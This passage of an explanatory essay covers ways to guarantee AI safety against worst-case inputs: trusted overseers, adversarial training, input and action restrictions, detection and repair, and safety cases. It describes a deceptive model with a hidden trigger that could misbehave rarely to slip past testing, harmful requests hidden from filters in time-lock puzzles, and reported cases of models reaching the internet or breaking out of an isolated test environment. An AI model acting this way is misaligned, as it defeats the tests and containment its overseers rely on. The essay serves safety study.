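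The overseer also has to be trustworthy. In Hubinger's proposal, the overseer is the model itself with help from people, so an unacceptable model could approve its own behaviour. One remedy is to make the overseer an older version of the model that the developers trust. If the overseer finds a problem, the developers search the saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it.

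Estimating the probabilities is hard too. Suppose a model misbehaves only on messages that are rude, false and in Latin, and each trait occurs in 2 of every 10,000 messages. If the traits are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion messages. If they always occur together, they do so in 2 of every 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The true probability depends on the people who write the messages, so even complete knowledge of the model would not settle it.

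Latent adversarial training searches over a model's activations, so it needs neither an input that triggers the bad behaviour nor a description of one. For the model with the RSA-2048 rule, the search would look for the activations that normally follow a successful check and set them directly. That works if a small change is enough to imitate a successful check. But a model could spread the check over many activations in such a tangled way that only a very large change would trigger the bad behaviour, and a search limited to small changes would miss it.

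### Restricting what the system may receive

A developer can also shrink the set of inputs until a search covers it. If a system accepts only a form with ten questions and five possible answers to each, it has 9,765,625 possible inputs, and the developer can test every one. Few people would want an advanced system this limited, but a bank might want one part of its software to be.

A looser restriction is to use the system only where its inputs resemble those in testing. Hubinger suggests deploying a model only in situations where it can't tell that it is being deployed. This also limits a deceptive model that tries to misbehave in deployment. If the developer catches any misbehaviour in testing and the model can't tell testing from deployment, its best strategy is to misbehave at random and rarely. This succeeds at most 25% of the time if testing is as long as deployment, and at most about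 3.5% of the time if testing is ten times as long. These limits assume the model can't distinguish the two at all, which Hubinger expects to be difficult to achieve, especially if the model is looking for differences.

A system can also refuse unfamiliar inputs. According to lecture notes from MIT, nobody has a formal definition of "the same object", so it is hard to specify which altered images a classifier should still recognise. The notes describe a defence by Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) that doesn't need such a definition. The attacker may submit any input, and the classifier must either answer correctly or decline to answer.

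A classifier could meet that requirement by never answering, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often it refuses ordinary inputs. The developer then has to specify what counts as ordinary. This guarantee covers any input from the attacker, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of a correct answer to every input.

Filtering is another way to enforce a restriction on inputs, but cryptography limits how well it can work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone does a set amount of computation. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, and a model with enough time can solve it and read the request. Any filter that runs much faster than the model lacks the time to solve the puzzle, and the paper proves that it can't tell these prompts from harmless ones.

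The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe. If they do, a developer can't rely on a low-compute filter to keep every harmful request away from a more powerful model. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that filters fail against the jailbreaks people actually write.

### Restricting what the system may do

Limiting a system's actions can give a guarantee that holds for every input. Cook's example is a program that calculates sines, which always lie between −1 and 1. If he rewrites it to return 0 every time, the answer is never off by more than 1. He can know this without testing any inputs, but the program is useless.

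Practical restrictions fall somewhere between that program and complete freedom. If an agent can only draft emails, and a person reads each one before sending it, the worst it can do directly is write a bad draft. The developer doesn't need to know which inputs would cause that. But this assumes the reader notices what is wrong with a draft, and a busy reader may approve hundreds a day without looking closely. Human review also removes the speed that made the agent attractive, so a company whose competitors restrict their agents less may be tempted to relax it.

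### Promising detection and repair

A developer can also accept that some inputs will cause failures and promise to find and fix them quickly. This promise is easier to keep because the developer doesn't have to claim anything about inputs that nobody has tried. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that robustness to worst-case inputs will continue to lag behind average performance. If so, developers need safety methods that still work when some component fails.

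Repairing failures after they occur suits what Ziegler and colleagues call low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic. Hubinger similarly argues that continued learning after release doesn't remove the difference between training and deployment, because failures in deployment, unlike those in training, may not be recoverable. Continued learning helps only if it raises the number of failures needed to cause irreversible harm.

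That number matters a great deal. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of at least k failures in n uses, after m clean tests, is about

( n / (m + n) )^k

If the system gets as much use as testing, the chance of at least one failure is 50%, but the chance of at least ten is about 0.1%. With a hundred times as much use as testing, the chance of at least ten failures is about 91%. At that level of use, being able to tolerate several failures helps little unless the developer notices the early ones and repairs or stops the system before the tenth.

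Incidents can go unnoticed for months. The earliest of Anthropic's three dated from April 2026, but the company found them in late July, when it began a review after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected anything. Anthropic identified all three incidents within about a day of starting the review, so most of the delay came before the review began.

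### Whether the restriction is true of deployment

Engineers in other industries already tie safety claims to a particular use. A safety case argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", according to the British institute's definition, which Anthropic quotes in a post on sabotage by AI models. The post adds that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible. A safety case fails if the environment turns out to be different, as it did in Anthropic's tests. "No internet access" was a clear restriction that would have ruled out all three incidents, but internet access was in fact available.

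The developer therefore has to check the restriction separately from the model. Anthropic says it and its partner should have validated every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the logs during the tests. Checking the routes is much easier than searching all possible inputs, because a network has a limited number of connections and engineers can examine each one.

Restricting a system gets harder when the model itself looks for ways around the restriction. Anthropic recounts that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. The environment was closed as far as its designers knew, and they could not test it against vulnerabilities nobody had found. A claim that a restriction will hold is therefore a claim about robustness to unforeseen attacks, and a test with a weaker model may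 not show whether it holds against a stronger one.
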